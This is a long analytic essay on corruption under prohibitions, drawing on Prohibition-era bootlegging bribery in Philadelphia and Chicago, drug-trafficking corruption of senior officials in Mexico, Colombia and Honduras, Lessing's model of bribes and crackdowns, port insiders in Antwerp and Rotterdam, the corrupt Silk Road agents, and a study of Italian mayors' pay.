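A federal permit was more useful to a bootlegger than a bribe, because bribing one patrolman gave no protection from the next. Drug companies with a permit could withdraw whisky from government-supervised warehouses to sell as medicine. Anyone who obtained a permit under false pretences could load a truck at the front gate and show valid papers to whoever stopped it.

In 1924 a Senate committee investigating Attorney General Harry Daugherty heard that such permits had been for sale. *American Corruption*, a report in New Zealand's Waimate Daily Advertiser that March, summarised the testimony of a New York drug importer who admitted representing bootleggers. He said he had paid $200,000 within three months to two influential men, who illegally obtained permits to withdraw 50,000 cases of liquor. He also said that permits cost $15 a case and that the money went to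 Jess Smith, Daugherty's closest associate.

These figures are inconsistent. At $15 a case, permits for 50,000 cases would have cost $750,000, but $200,000 is only $4 a case. The importer may have paid only part of the price, or the newspaper may have combined separate deals. He also described how Justice Department officials divided the money paid for their influence.

The U.S. Senate's *George Remus Senate Testimony* (1924) comes from the same hearings, which examined Daugherty's failure to prosecute certain cases. Remus, the lawyer who arranged the hijacking of his own medicinal whisky, said he too had paid Smith.

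No court tested these claims against Smith, who had died in 1923. Daugherty resigned within days of the importer's testimony. He later stood trial twice in a separate case about seized German property, and neither jury could agree on a verdict. The importer and Remus were both describing their own crimes, which makes their accounts somewhat more believable, but they also had an interest in spreading the blame. Remus's guilt is better established, since a jury had convicted him of breaking the Prohibition law.

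Industrial alcohol was available in larger quantities than medicinal whisky. Manufacturers needed it for paint, perfume, hair tonic and many other products. Distilleries needed a government permit to produce it, and chemicals were then added to make it unfit to drink, a process known as denaturing. Completely denatured alcohol needed no further permit, but many industries could not use it, so the government also allowed milder formulas. Companies needed a permit to withdraw this specially denatured alcohol, because a competent chemist could make it drinkable again.

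Most diversion took place at this last stage. A company with a permit sold its hair tonic or perfume to a fictitious customer, and the alcohol went to bootleggers. Companies did not have to trace their products beyond the first sale. Kenyon described nineteen railway carloads of alcohol from one West Virginia chemical company, all addressed to firms that did not exist. They were seized within about two months of 1927. In one western district, drug stores, hospitals and other lawful users needed about 60,000 gallons a year, but four times that much arrived in 1929.

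The director of Prohibition estimated that 9 million proof gallons were diverted nationwide in the year to June 1930, while a statistician estimated 15 million. The Wickersham Commission warned that all such figures were largely guesswork.

Kenyon describes a fake chemical company that could handle 80,000 gallons of alcohol a month, enough to make 240,000 gallons of bootleg whisky. At his price of $30 a gallon, this would have sold for $7.2 million a month. Even if the company ran far below capacity, the official who could approve or cancel its permit controlled sales worth more than he would earn in a lifetime.

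People found several ways to use that official's power. Gangsters got men with decent reputations to apply for permits on their behalf. Lawyers with political connections made a business of obtaining permits and getting cancelled ones restored, and federal courts sometimes ordered the government to issue a permit that an administrator had refused. Kenyon also reported that people blackmailed some lawful permit holders by threatening to have their permits cancelled.

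Cancelling a brewery's permit could even make enforcement harder. Inspectors could visit a brewery at any time while it had a permit to make near-beer, which brewers produced by making real beer and removing the alcohol. Once the brewery lost its permit, inspectors needed a search warrant, and it was difficult to gather enough evidence for one without going inside.

The government did tighten control over the production of industrial alcohol. By 1930, fewer than thirty companies held the basic permits to make it, at about fifty plants, and from 1928 the government limited each plant's output. A government employee had to be present whenever a plant operated. But modern plants worked so fast that these employees could not do all the required tests, and most of them did not know enough physics and chemistry to measure the output. The commission concluded that the real safeguard was the honesty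 of the large producers. It thought they had been trustworthy so far, but it expected organised lawbreakers to turn to them if other supplies became harder to get.

### The Philadelphia inquiry of 1928

Testimony about bribes usually comes from people with something to gain by it. In Philadelphia, investigators found the bootleggers' own accounts.

In 1928 a judge instructed a grand jury to investigate two gang murders, and witnesses soon described the city's liquor business. According to Time, investigators recovered three wheelbarrow loads of ledgers from the former offices of Max "Boo Boo" Hoff, a boxing promoter and alleged bootlegging boss, where the bootleggers had posed as an investment company. The ledgers listed $29,400 in bribes to the police from a single distilling plant over five months. They also listed $800 a month to one police official and $10,000 in one month to another.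 A new federal Prohibition agent would have needed more than four years to earn $10,000.

Time also reported that policemen had paid as much as $1,000 to join Enforcement Unit No. 1, the squad that raided bootleggers. The unit was famous because of Smedley Butler, a Marine general who ran the city's public safety department from 1923 to 1925 and frightened both the gangs and his own men. After he left, a place on the squad became valuable because its members could take bribes from bootleggers.

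If the unit paid no more than other police work, an officer would not have spent $1,000 to join it unless he expected to make at least that much on the side. An honest officer would have had no reason to pay, so selling the posts tended to fill the unit with officers who planned to take bribes. Unlike recruits who would pay Becker and Stigler's entrance fee in return for high lawful pay, these officers were apparently buying access to bribes.

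Time reported that six weeks into the investigation, District Attorney John Monaghan had arrested 33 policemen. Because of a notebook from a raid on a small still, he summoned 23 of them at once: a captain, seven sergeants, three detectives and twelve patrolmen. After hours of questioning, several broke down, and all 23 went to jail on charges of bribery and extortion.

Monaghan also arrested Matthew Patterson, a state legislator and the Republican leader of his ward. A lawyer testified that Patterson had hired him to collect money "for campaign purposes" and that he had received $12,195 from a saloonkeeper over six months. The prosecution said this was protection money from twenty speakeasies, which would be about $100 a month from each.

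These are arrests and charges. Time relied heavily on Monaghan, who liked to make dramatic statements to the press. The mayor, the district attorney and the judge all belonged to the Republican organisation that ran the city, and some observers suspected a publicity campaign. But the inquiry reached a ward leader from the same organisation.

The ledgers are better evidence than most testimony, because the bootleggers wrote them to keep track of their money and did not expect prosecutors to read them. They are not conclusive, since a go-between could have written down $800 for a police official and kept some or all of it. Bank records give some independent support. Kenyon wrote that the grand jury found policemen depositing more than their salaries. Bootleggers had accounts of up to $11 million at one bank, and its officers testified that they did not know any of these customers.

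The mayor, Harry Mackey, responded by transferring about 4,800 policemen to new stations without warning. Each captain had to report on conditions in his old precinct before the move, and the new captain had a week to write his own report. Mackey planned to compare the two. A captain who had been protecting speakeasies would have to disclose them or risk his successor doing so. The transfers also separated officers from the people who bribed them, but those people could still approach the new officers.

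### Chicago and the move up the ladder

Patterson's alleged business raises the question of whom a large criminal organisation should pay. The owner of one speakeasy needs the local patrolman's cooperation. A syndicate with hundreds of speakeasies would have to pay many patrolmen, any of whom might talk or ask for more. It may do better to pay a politician who can tell the police to stay away.

Chicago's records fit this idea. *The ties that bribe* (Joseph and Smith, 2021) compares the city's organised crime network in 1900–1919 with the network during Prohibition. It uses the Capone Database, which draws on the files of the Chicago Crime Commission and other archives, to map the largest connected group of people linked by recorded criminal ties. The percentages and totals in the table come from the American Society of Criminology's *Corruption in Chicago Before, During Prohibition Varied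 Based on Time, Position, Context*, and the approximate head counts are calculated from them.

| | 1900–1919 | 1920–1933 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the network | 267 | 937 |
| Criminal ties between them | 789 | 3,250 |
| Police share | 14% (about 37 people) | 2.6% (about 24 people) |
| Politicians' share | 5% (about 13 people) | 5% (about 47 people) |

The police share would have fallen even if the same officers had stayed, because the network more than tripled. But the number of police also seems to have fallen, by about a third, while the number of politicians rose to between three and four times its earlier level. The network went from nearly three policemen for every politician before Prohibition to about two politicians for every policeman during it.

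Politicians also stayed close to the network's well-connected core, while the police moved further from it. Joseph and Smith argue that moderately profitable crime leads to frequent, everyday corruption of people who are only slightly involved, and that as profits rise, corruption shifts to fewer, more deeply involved people at higher political levels.

Higher pay, better hiring and surprise transfers target low-ranking officers. They do little about a politician who can order those officers to leave a brewery alone, or have them moved if they refuse. Enforcement can then stop without any of the officers taking a bribe. Kenyon described an agent whose superiors transferred him before an election because his raids were hurting the party and its fundraising. Political bosses told other officers to ease off until a particular vote was over.

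However, the archives may exaggerate the shift. The database contains only incidents that someone discovered, wrote down and kept a record of, and some of those records may be wrong. Chicago businessmen founded the Crime Commission in 1919, so it could follow events as they happened only in the later period. Its investigators may have taken more interest in a politician who dined with Al Capone than in a patrolman who took $5 from a bar, especially once such payments had become routine.

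The method also leaves out any patrolman who took money from one speakeasy but had no recorded tie to anyone in the main network. The number of police in the network could therefore fall even as the number taking bribes rose.

Philadelphia's inquiry gives some reason to suspect this. It led to the arrest of one legislator and 33 policemen, which looks more like Chicago before Prohibition than during it. The difference may be due to Monaghan's method of starting from bootleggers' notebooks and ledgers, where small payments to patrolmen would appear. Kenyon thought the two levels depended on each other. He wrote that speakeasies could stay open on streets where policemen constantly passed only because someone was paying for protection, and that the ward politicians who protected them must have had powerful bosses behind them.

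The safest conclusion from the Chicago study is that as organised crime grew, so did the number of politicians in it. The study is much weaker evidence that fewer policemen took bribes.

### Corruption before 1920

The economist Mark Thornton, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that Prohibition caused the corruption of the 1920s. He writes that everyone from major politicians to "the cop on the beat" took bribes, and that the Bureau of Prohibition remained corrupt despite more money and a reorganisation. He also writes that repeal greatly reduced both crime and corruption.

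Thornton supports this with statements by officials, including Lincoln Andrews's description of large, well-financed conspiracies across the country and Henry Anderson's remark that the purchase of official protection was "widespread and notorious." Thornton calls Anderson the commissioner of Prohibition, but he was a member of the Wickersham Commission and did not help run the bureau. Both statements describe how much corruption there was during Prohibition. To show that Prohibition caused it, Thornton would need to compare it with corruption before Prohibition. For the period after repeal, he gives figures on homicide and other crimes, but none on corruption.

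Corruption was common before 1920. The Wickersham Commission said brewers and wholesalers owned or controlled most saloons and pressed them to sell as much as possible. Many saloons constantly broke operating rules, and the liquor business corrupted the police on a wide scale. When a city tried to revoke a saloon's licence, the brewer often paid lawyers to fight the case. Many saloonkeepers were local political leaders, and the industry raised large funds to defeat legislators who opposed it. The commission thought the saloon and the liquor trade's corrupt political influence did more than anything else to win support for Prohibition.

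On this account, Prohibition was partly a response to corruption. Before 1920, police already made up 14 percent of Chicago's recorded crime network, and the city's politicians were deeply involved.

The commission nevertheless judged that corruption under Prohibition covered "a new and larger field" and was more extensive. Kenyon agreed, and thought earlier corruption had involved smaller sums and been less widespread and less open. Neither had figures for the two periods. The commission also noted that corruption tends to increase after wars, which would have made the early 1920s worse with or without Prohibition. Kenyon did not believe the war could account for all of the corruption.

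The evidence for Thornton's argument is strongest at the federal level. Local police had taken money from saloons for decades, but the commission reported corruption in services previously above suspicion. In many places, illegal producers operated under the protection of a federal marshal or the marshal's assistants. A new kind of lawyer also appeared in the federal courts, carrying messages between bootleggers and political organisations and arranging protection in return for campaign contributions. These federal services had existed long before 1920, so the commission was comparing them with their own past. No such comparison is possible for the 1,604 dismissals from the Prohibition service, which began work only in 1920.

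The years before 1920 are also a poor guide to life without bans. During the 1917 debate on the amendment, senators heard that 26 states had already passed prohibition laws and that more than 60 percent of Americans lived in dry areas. Where saloons were still allowed, they often came with gambling and commercial vice, much of it illegal. Saloonkeepers who sold whisky legally therefore still had other bans they could bribe officials to ignore.

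This evidence weakens the claim that national Prohibition created the corruption, but it supports the broader claim that bans on popular goods and services produce money for bribes. It also shows that a legal industry can corrupt its regulators. Before 1920, brewers had lawful profits to protect and could spend money openly on lawyers and election campaigns, while bootleggers could do so only through go-betweens. Prohibition removed much of that lawful influence and left a trade that needed protection from the police, the courts and the federal government every day it operated.

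## Case reports from drug-producing and drug-importing states

American Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years. Drug bans have lasted far longer and apply in almost every country, and traffickers have bought protection from officials far more senior than the ward politicians of Philadelphia and Chicago. The cases below start with patrol officers and end with heads of state.

### From patrolmen to presidents

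Drug gangs in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, the city's poor informal settlements, call their regular protection payment to the police the *arrego*. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2014) cites the boss of the city's largest favela, who reported regularly paying half of his revenue in bribes and often having little or no profit left. A boss arrested in the Mexican state of Veracruz testified that he paid $2.5 million a month, about 75 percent of revenue. Traffickers' own figures may be unreliable, but a study that followed 230 traffickers in Rio also found that extortion was common. The police had extorted money from 54 percent of them and had arrested 53 percent at least once.

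Traffickers who bribe the head of an agency can get protection well beyond a single neighbourhood. In December 1996 Mexico put General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo in charge of its drug-enforcement institute, and American officials praised his integrity. Within three months the government arrested him for protecting Amado Carrillo Fuentes, then one of the country's most powerful traffickers. The general had moved into an apartment he could not have afforded on his salary. He had earned his reputation partly by pursuing a rival organisation, which also helped Carrillo Fuentes. Mexican courts convicted him, and he died in 2013 while still under sentence.

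Genaro García Luna was Mexico's secretary of public security, a cabinet post, from 2006 to 2012, while President Felipe Calderón was sending the army against the cartels. The Sinaloa cartel paid him millions of dollars for a decade of help, according to the US Justice Department's *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*. His help allowed the cartel to move more than a million kilograms of cocaine to the United States. Trial witnesses said he leaked secrets to the cartel in the same years that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was giving him awards (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

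A jury in Brooklyn convicted García Luna on all five counts in February 2023 after a four-week trial (DEA, 2023). The judge sentenced him to 38 years and four months in prison and fined him $2 million. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the defence had lacked information it could have used to challenge two witnesses, a former federal policeman and a former state treasurer. An appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction and sentence on 7 December 2026, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Corte de EE.UU. ratifica condena de 38 años de prisión* (2026). The judges found that prosecutors had not hidden the information. They also accepted evidence of the wealth García Luna and his family had built up, which was similar to the evidence of policemen's bank deposits that the Philadelphia grand jury examined.

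Bribing a minister can cost little relative to the value of the drugs he protects. Even if Sinaloa's bribes to García Luna had totaled $100 million, that would have been $100 for each kilogram of cocaine, when the wholesale price in the United States was more than $20,000 per kilogram. The cartel still had to pay other people, and a minister cannot guarantee the cooperation of every soldier at every checkpoint.

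In Colombia, drug money reached a presidential campaign. According to Lessing, the leaders of the Cali cartel offered huge donations to both major candidates in 1994 in exchange for a negotiated amnesty, a plan they called the Champagne Project. Ernesto Samper won the election, and within days recordings of cartel leaders discussing payments to his campaign became public. Colombian courts later convicted the campaign's treasurer and its manager, who had since served as defence minister. Samper said he hadn't known about the money. The lower house of Congress, which had to decide whether he should face trial, voted in 1996 to close the case, and he finished his term.

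But the cartel did not get its amnesty. Police arrested its leaders in 1995, while Samper was president and under heavy American pressure, and Colombia later extradited two of them to the United States. A cartel cannot sue a politician who takes its money and fails to deliver. The more public the favour has to be, the harder it is to deliver, since a president cannot grant an amnesty unnoticed the way a policeman can ignore a truck.

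Juan Orlando Hernández led the Honduran Congress and was then president of Honduras from 2014 to 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Juan Orlando Hernandez, Former President Of Honduras, Sentenced To 45 Years*, traffickers in Honduras, Mexico and elsewhere paid him millions of dollars, which he used to rise in politics. He supported and took credit for extraditing traffickers who threatened his hold on power, while privately promising those who paid him and followed his instructions that they would be safe in Honduras. Heavily armed national police officers guarded cocaine on its way through the country. He and his partners moved more than 400 tons of it in all.

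Honduras extradited former president Juan Orlando Hernández in April 2022, within three months of his leaving office. The Justice Department's *Juan Orlando Hernandez, Former President Of Honduras, Convicted In Manhattan Federal Court* reports that a New York jury found him guilty on all three counts in March 2024. That June, the judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison and fined him $8 million. His brother, a former congressman, had already received a life sentence. A former chief of the national police and a cousin of Hernández who had served in the force both pleaded guilty to taking part in the conspiracy. This is the clearest example of state capture among these cases because the convictions reached both the presidency and the police.

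President Donald Trump pardoned Hernández on 1 December 2025, after Hernández had spent a little over three and a half years in American custody, about 8 percent of his sentence. Honduras still had a warrant for his arrest on charges of fraud and money laundering, but it was suspended in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Honduras ex-President Hernandez to return home after Trump pardon* (2026), and he flew home the next month. On 1 September a judge in Tegucigalpa dismissed that case, which concerned about $10.8 million in public money allegedly diverted to his election campaign between 2010 and 2013. Prosecutors could still appeal, according to Aristegui Noticias' September 2026 report. Hernández says he is innocent.

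A pardon is a political act, and the Honduran judge was ruling on different charges, so neither decision was a court's finding that the drug evidence was wrong. The pardon still matters for deterrence, whatever the reasons for it, because a 45-year sentence that ends after four years deters much less than its length suggests.

In July 1980, drug traffickers helped finance the military coup that brought General Luis García Meza to power in Bolivia. His interior minister, Luis Arce Gómez, then protected favoured traffickers and took payments from them. The United States cut off most of its aid, and García Meza fell after about a year. An American jury convicted Arce Gómez of cocaine trafficking in 1991, and Bolivia's supreme court convicted García Meza in 1993, largely for other crimes of his regime.

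General Gutiérrez Rebollo made arrests, the minister García Luna won awards, and President Hernández approved extraditions. All three got real results against some traffickers. An enforcer paid by traffickers has good reason to pursue their rivals hard, so a high count of seizures or arrests is weak evidence that he is honest. A list of the people he never arrests would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely know who should be on it.

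### Who owns the protection business

García Luna sold help to an organisation that existed independently of him. In other places, officials run the protection business themselves and sell protection to traffickers.

Mexico's Federal Security Directorate (DFS in Spanish) was the model of this second arrangement. The government founded it in 1947 as the president's political police, when the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) controlled almost all of Mexican politics. According to the historian Luis Astorga, whom Lessing cites, the DFS collected part of the traffickers' profits in exchange for protection and kept their violence and political ambitions in check. A trafficker who broke the rules faced swift punishment. For decades this arrangement produced large bribes, few serious attempts at enforcement and little fighting between traffickers and the state.

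Mexicans called the right to run the drug business in an area *la plaza*, a concession that the authorities granted. The DFS could take the concession from one trafficker and give it to another, whereas a cartel that has bought a minister, as in García Luna's case, can try to buy his successor. In Rio, gangs and police argued daily over the balance of power between them. A senior trafficker told Lessing that if his gang paid the police everything they asked for, "we'd end up just working for them."

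Anti-corruption measures designed for officials who sell favours may not work on officials who run the trafficking themselves. Becker and Stigler's wage premium, for example, works only if superiors are honest. Superiors in the DFS expected a share of the money, so an officer was more likely to lose his job for refusing to collect it than for collecting it. Arresting traffickers did not help either, because the agency could replace them.

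The government closed the agency in 1985 after corruption scandals, which ended the agency's business but not the drug trade or the bribes. Over the next fifteen years the PRI lost control of cities, states, Congress and finally the presidency, and different parties came to command the municipal, state and federal police. A trafficker who had paid one force could now lose his cargo to another, and no single official could promise protection or credibly threaten to withdraw it.

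Honduras does not fit neatly on either side. Traffickers paid for Hernández's rise, which looks like buying influence. But once in office he decided who would be extradited, and the police under him escorted drug shipments. His brother was himself a trafficker. By then it would have been hard to say whether the traffickers were buying the government's services or the government was buying theirs.

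### Why a crackdown raises the price

The Rio and Veracruz bosses who gave up half or more of their revenue were bargaining with officials who could take nearly all of it. The bribe-or-threat model covers groups that threaten officials, but not officials who threaten criminals. Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, added threats by officials to the model.

In one model, a cartel first decides whether to buy weapons. It then learns its profit, which the police do not know. The police demand a bribe to leave it alone. The cartel can pay, or it can refuse and either hide from the police or fight them.

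Take a cartel that has no weapons and will hide if it refuses. Let *L* be the share of its profit that it would lose to enforcement, *Y* the most profit it could have made, and *k* the punishment that the police expect for taking a bribe, expressed in money. The police will not accept less than *k*, and the cartel will never pay more than *LY*. When profits are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the best price for the police to ask is halfway between the two:

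*b* = (*k* + *LY*)/2.

A larger demand would bring in more money each time the cartel paid, but a cartel that had a poor month would be more likely to refuse. Suppose the cartel's monthly profit is between $5 million and $15 million, and *k* is $1 million. The table shows what happens when the government orders a crackdown that raises the share a hiding cartel would lose from 40 to 60 percent.

| | Before the crackdown | After the crackdown |
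|---|---|---|
| Bribe the police demand | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| Chance that the cartel pays | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Average monthly income from bribes | $2.2 million | $3.3 million |
| Expected punishment needed to stop all bribery | $6 million | $9 million |

The government gets the extra enforcement it wanted only in the months when the cartel refuses to pay. Those months become rarer, and the police earn 50 percent more from bribes. Bribery also becomes harder to stop, because larger bribes take harsher punishments to deter. Lessing (2012), in *Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying*, calls this a fundamental dilemma, in which leaders cannot crack down on traffickers without giving corrupt enforcers more leverage over those traffickers.

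A cartel can push the bribe back down by arming itself, because police will settle for less if the alternative is a gunfight. In the formula, every $1 million of harm the police expect lowers the bribe by $500,000. Weapons also protect the cargo. A Mexican army commander pointed out that disciplined soldiers win shoot-outs against untrained gunmen, but that the gunmen may be delaying the troops while others move the drugs.

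Weapons cost money and attract attention, so most traffickers in most countries prefer to hide. One of Lessing's simulations shows how a crackdown can change that choice. Under light enforcement, a cartel that refuses to pay bribes loses 24 percent of its profit if it hides and 18 percent if it fights, a difference too small to justify buying weapons. After a crackdown, the losses rise to 44 percent and 28 percent. The weapons are then worth buying, and the cartel ends up fighting the police about 30 percent of the time.

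Whether a crackdown makes cartels fight more often depends on two conditions. The first is whether officers fear the cartel's guns more than punishment for taking bribes. If they do, tougher enforcement makes an armed cartel fight more often. If bribery is rare and dangerous for an officer, tougher enforcement makes fighting less likely. The second condition is what Lessing calls conditionality, the extent to which the state hits violent traffickers harder than nonviolent ones. A cartel gains little by avoiding violence if it will face the army anyway.

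High conditionality can also end bribery, because the police can then do so little to a quiet cartel that it has little reason to bribe them. In the example above, suppose their orders let the police take no more than 6 percent of a quiet cartel's profit. Even in its best month, the cartel would pay at most $900,000 to be left alone. That is less than the $1 million punishment an officer would risk by accepting, so there would be no bribes.

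Colombian traffickers in the 1980s used violence both to corrupt enforcers and to change the law. Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín cartel, offered judges and police "silver or lead", meaning a bribe or a bullet, and his men killed hundreds of them. Lessing calls this violent corruption, because the threat lowers the bribe an enforcer will accept. Escobar also used bombings and kidnappings to pressure the government to stop extraditing traffickers, and he announced that he was disbanding his forces when a constitutional assembly banned extradition in 1991. Lessing calls this violent lobbying. It has been rarer than violent corruption because a change in the law helps every trafficker, so each would rather leave the campaign to others, while a bribed policeman helps only the trafficker who bribed him. Colombia's cartels were at peace with one another when Escobar's campaign began, and he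 could tax them to fund it.

The Cali cartel tried to avoid violence. Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, one of its leaders, said, "We don't kill judges... we buy them." The cartel made its offers to presidential candidates a year after Escobar's death.

Protecting enforcers can temporarily increase violence. In the early 1980s many Colombian officials were too afraid of Escobar to prosecute him, so he seldom had to carry out his threats. Later in the decade the government let some judges work anonymously, which encouraged officials to pursue him. Lessing thinks this may have contributed to the wave of murdered judges that followed.

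### Opposite results in Mexico and Rio

Calderón began his crackdown in December 2006, days after taking office. He had won the election by 0.58 percentage points, his opponent refused to accept the result, and he needed to show that he treated everyone alike. He promised to fight all cartels equally, with "no truce and no quarter." The army, navy and federal police each received a list of cartel leaders to catch. They competed to catch the most famous ones and had little reason to go easier on a group that had stopped shooting.

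Violence between cartels and the state rose ninefold in six years. Near the end of Calderón's term, his government began to single out the Zetas, the most openly violent cartel, though it denied doing so. In 2012 the Zetas began playing down their hostility to the state, and one captured leader described ordering his men in Veracruz to lie low while federal forces were there.

Rio de Janeiro had been through decades of similar crackdowns. Police entered favelas shooting, and surrendering did little to protect traffickers. In one set of cases from the 1990s, police who shot non-white people in favelas killed more than eight for each one they wounded. In 2007, the year of a failed invasion of the Alemão favelas, police killed 1,330 civilians.

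The state government adopted a new policy, called Pacification, the next year. It announced each occupation in advance, so that traffickers could leave or put away their guns, and then installed permanent police units whose main job was to prevent violence. José Beltrame, the security secretary, said openly that he did not expect to end drug dealing. When journalists showed him film of drug sales in an occupied favela, he replied that nobody in the film seemed to be armed. In 2010 he sent 2,700 police and soldiers back into Alemão, where he expected a bloody battle with at least 500 armed traffickers. The operation took a few hours, and three people died. By 2012, violence between traffickers and the state had fallen by 68 percent.

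Pacification also brought in new recruits with different training, which could explain some of the improvement. Lessing doubts that the recruits and their training were decisive, because traffickers stopped fighting while army and elite police units still held many of the favelas. A small pilot from 2001 also supports his view. Police in a few favelas left alone traffickers who did not carry guns openly, sell near schools or employ children, and homicides there fell to zero in the first year. When a hard-line commander took over in 2003, the traffickers resumed fighting.

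Rio's improvement did not last. Pacification decayed over the next decade, and in 2019 police in the state killed 1,814 people, far more than in 2007. In October 2025, one police operation in Alemão and the neighbouring Penha favelas left more than 120 people dead. This is consistent with Lessing's argument, since traffickers who no longer expect lenient treatment have less reason to hide their guns. But the state also ran out of money in those years, and the gangs changed, so these factors may also explain the violence.

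Lessing, writing before García Luna's arrest, described Calderón's crackdown in Mexico as impartial by design, while noting that the government had to deny favouring Sinaloa. García Luna, who was in charge of the federal police, was on Sinaloa's payroll. If he steered raids towards its rivals, the crackdown was conditional on payment instead of peaceful behaviour. Rivals would then have had as much reason to fight as under an impartial crackdown, and Sinaloa would have had a reason to keep paying.

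The argument also doesn't cover most Mexican drug killings, since about 88 percent were between cartels. Lessing's figures for both countries count shootings and deaths, and his evidence on the price of bribes consists of statements by a few traffickers. The claim that crackdowns raise that price therefore rests mainly on the logic of the model. That logic is plausible and the whisky example fits it, but none of these studies tracked the price of police bribes before and after a crackdown.

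Rio's compromise would be hard to copy in a ban on AI agents. A government that minds gunfights more than drug sales can spare dealers who avoid violence. But a ban on agents would aim to stop people from running them at all, and an agent run quietly is no safer than one that attracts attention. Inspectors would therefore need the power to punish quiet violators, and corrupt inspectors could take bribes not to use it.

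### Port workers and the Silk Road agents

In wealthy importing countries, traffickers often need a small favour from someone with no rank. Much of Europe's cocaine arrives at Antwerp and Rotterdam, hidden in containers of fruit or other lawful goods whose owners may not know it is there. The traffickers have to reach the container before the owner does, or remove the drugs unseen.

For years, the simplest way for traffickers to collect a container from a port was to buy a code. The shipping company gave the code to the lawful importer, and any driver who presented it at the terminal could collect the container. An employee with access to the booking system could copy the code and sell it to traffickers, who then sent their own driver a few hours early. Other traffickers have paid crane drivers or planners to put a container somewhere easy to reach, or paid staff to lend out an access pass.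 Police learned much about these deals in 2021, when Belgian, Dutch and French investigators read messages on Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network popular with traffickers.

A tonne of cocaine is worth well over €10 million wholesale in Europe. A bribe of one percent of that would give a port employee more than €100,000 for a few minutes' work, which may be more than twice their annual salary. The employee need not know what is in the container, which probably makes the first favour easier to agree to and the next one harder to refuse. Dock workers have also received threats against their families, so they, like Colombian judges, can face a choice between a bribe and violence.

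Both ports have been replacing the codes with digital permissions that pass from one identified company to the next. With these permissions, clerks no longer see a number that anybody can use. This removes one thing employees could sell, though it does not make them more honest.

The two agents who stole from Silk Road had official power as well as access. Silk Road was an online market, open from 2011 to 2013, where people bought illegal drugs with the digital currency bitcoin. Carl Force of the DEA and Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service investigated it as members of a federal task force in Baltimore. Force's job was to befriend the site's operator, Ross Ulbricht, under a false identity. He kept bitcoin that Ulbricht paid to that identity and invented another to sell Ulbricht information about the investigation.

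Bridges stole from Silk Road without needing a bribe. In January 2013 the task force arrested a Silk Road employee, who gave the agents his login details. Bridges used them to take about 20,000 bitcoin, then worth around $350,000, from accounts on the site. The theft was made to look like the employee's work, and Ulbricht believed it.

Other federal investigators caught Force and Bridges, partly because all bitcoin transactions are recorded publicly. Both pleaded guilty in 2015. Force was sentenced to six and a half years in prison and Bridges to just under six. Bridges later admitted to using a digital key he had kept to steal another 1,600 bitcoin that the government had already seized, and a judge added two years to his sentence.

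Neither agent was senior, and no reasonable wage premium for their jobs could have matched $350,000. They had a password and very little supervision. The theft also shows a limit of theories about bribery, which assume that someone pays the official, because nobody offered Bridges anything. A lab insider with access to model weights is in much the same position, and so is a cloud technician who can alter a customer's records.

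### Why the exposed cases are a poor sample

García Luna and Hernández stood trial in New York only after they had left office. American prosecutors pursued them because the cocaine was going to the United States, and because traffickers they had already caught were willing to testify in the hope of shorter sentences. An official who protected heroin bound for Europe, or whose partners never went to prison, would be much less likely to appear in a record like this. Mexican courts did convict a general, and Colombian courts convicted two senior campaign officials, but unusual evidence had exposed them, an apartment in the general's case and a set of tapes in the officials' case.

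The cases also leave out honest officials. Someone who turned down Sinaloa's money in 2007 and said nothing left no court file. The cases therefore cannot show what share of drug-enforcement chiefs take bribes, or how large the bribes usually have to be. They do show that some officials took bribes at every level up to the presidency, and that awards from a foreign agency did not prove an official was honest.

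Corruption can also attract trafficking, because traffickers choose their routes and prefer countries where the police are cheap to bribe and the courts are slow. Suppose two neighbouring countries differ only in that one has honest police and the other does not, and a cartel sends nine-tenths of its cocaine through the corrupt one. The country with more drugs would have more corruption, even if the drugs had not corrupted a single officer there.

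Mexico's history suggests that drug money corrupts officials and that corruption also attracts the drug trade. In the 1990s, American patrols closed the Caribbean routes and pushed much of the cocaine trade into Mexico. This shift began outside the country, so Mexican corruption cannot have been its only cause. It also brought in far more money for bribes. But the DFS had been selling protection for decades by then, so officials already knew how to charge traffickers for it.

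Small, poor states are the least able to resist when a trafficking route moves into them. Lessing points out that drug profits in Central America far exceed what governments have to spend, so Honduras could hardly have paid its police more than traffickers could. The state's weakness may have attracted the trade, and the trade then funded a president who kept the state weak. Separating these effects would take studies that, for example, change pay or audits in some places and not in others, but no government has run such a trial on presidential corruption.

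## Field experiments and statistical studies of pay, audits and independence

Governments and researchers have tested pay rises and audits on less powerful officials, including small-town mayors, highway police and village road builders. Most of the sums involved are small. But each study compares people who experienced a reform with similar people who did not, so it gives better evidence of the reform's effect than the American records of the 1920s do.

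### A pay rise for Italian mayors

Italian law ties the pay of a mayor and the mayor's cabinet to the town's population at the last census. Mayors of towns just above 5,000 people earn 28.6 percent more than mayors of towns just below, and the other cabinet members earn more than three times as much. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) compares towns on either side of this cutoff, which are otherwise much alike. Most of its estimates use about 1,100 towns within roughly 1,400 residents of the cutoff.

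The researchers could not observe bribes, so they searched more than half a million public contracts from 2013 to 2020 for practices that help mafia firms. Officials can price a contract just below the threshold for stricter competition rules, or invite very few firms to bid. They can also let the winner subcontract the work, which in Italy is often how the parties carry out a corrupt deal.

All three habits were less common in the towns with better-paid politicians. In the later version of *Plata y Plomo*, the excess of public-works contracts priced just below the thresholds was 5.7 percentage points smaller in these towns. They also invited about 25 percent more firms to bid on public works, and the share of works contracts that winners passed on to subcontractors was 4.4 points lower. The differences for goods and services were too small to distinguish from chance. Mafia firms work mainly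 in construction, so the pattern is consistent with mayors refusing them favours.

The same towns also had more threats and attacks against officials. Avviso Pubblico, an Italian anti-corruption group, recorded 2,464 criminal threats and attacks against public officials between 2014 and 2020. The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) reports that the chance of criminals targeting a member of the town's executive at least once was 6.3 percentage points higher above the 5,000-resident cutoff. The effect is large, since only about 8 percent of cabinets elected after 2011 were ever targets. Nearly half of the incidents were threats, and most of the others were property damage, such as a car burned outside an official's house. One person was killed. Town councillors, whose pay does not change at the cutoff, faced no more attacks above it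 than below it.

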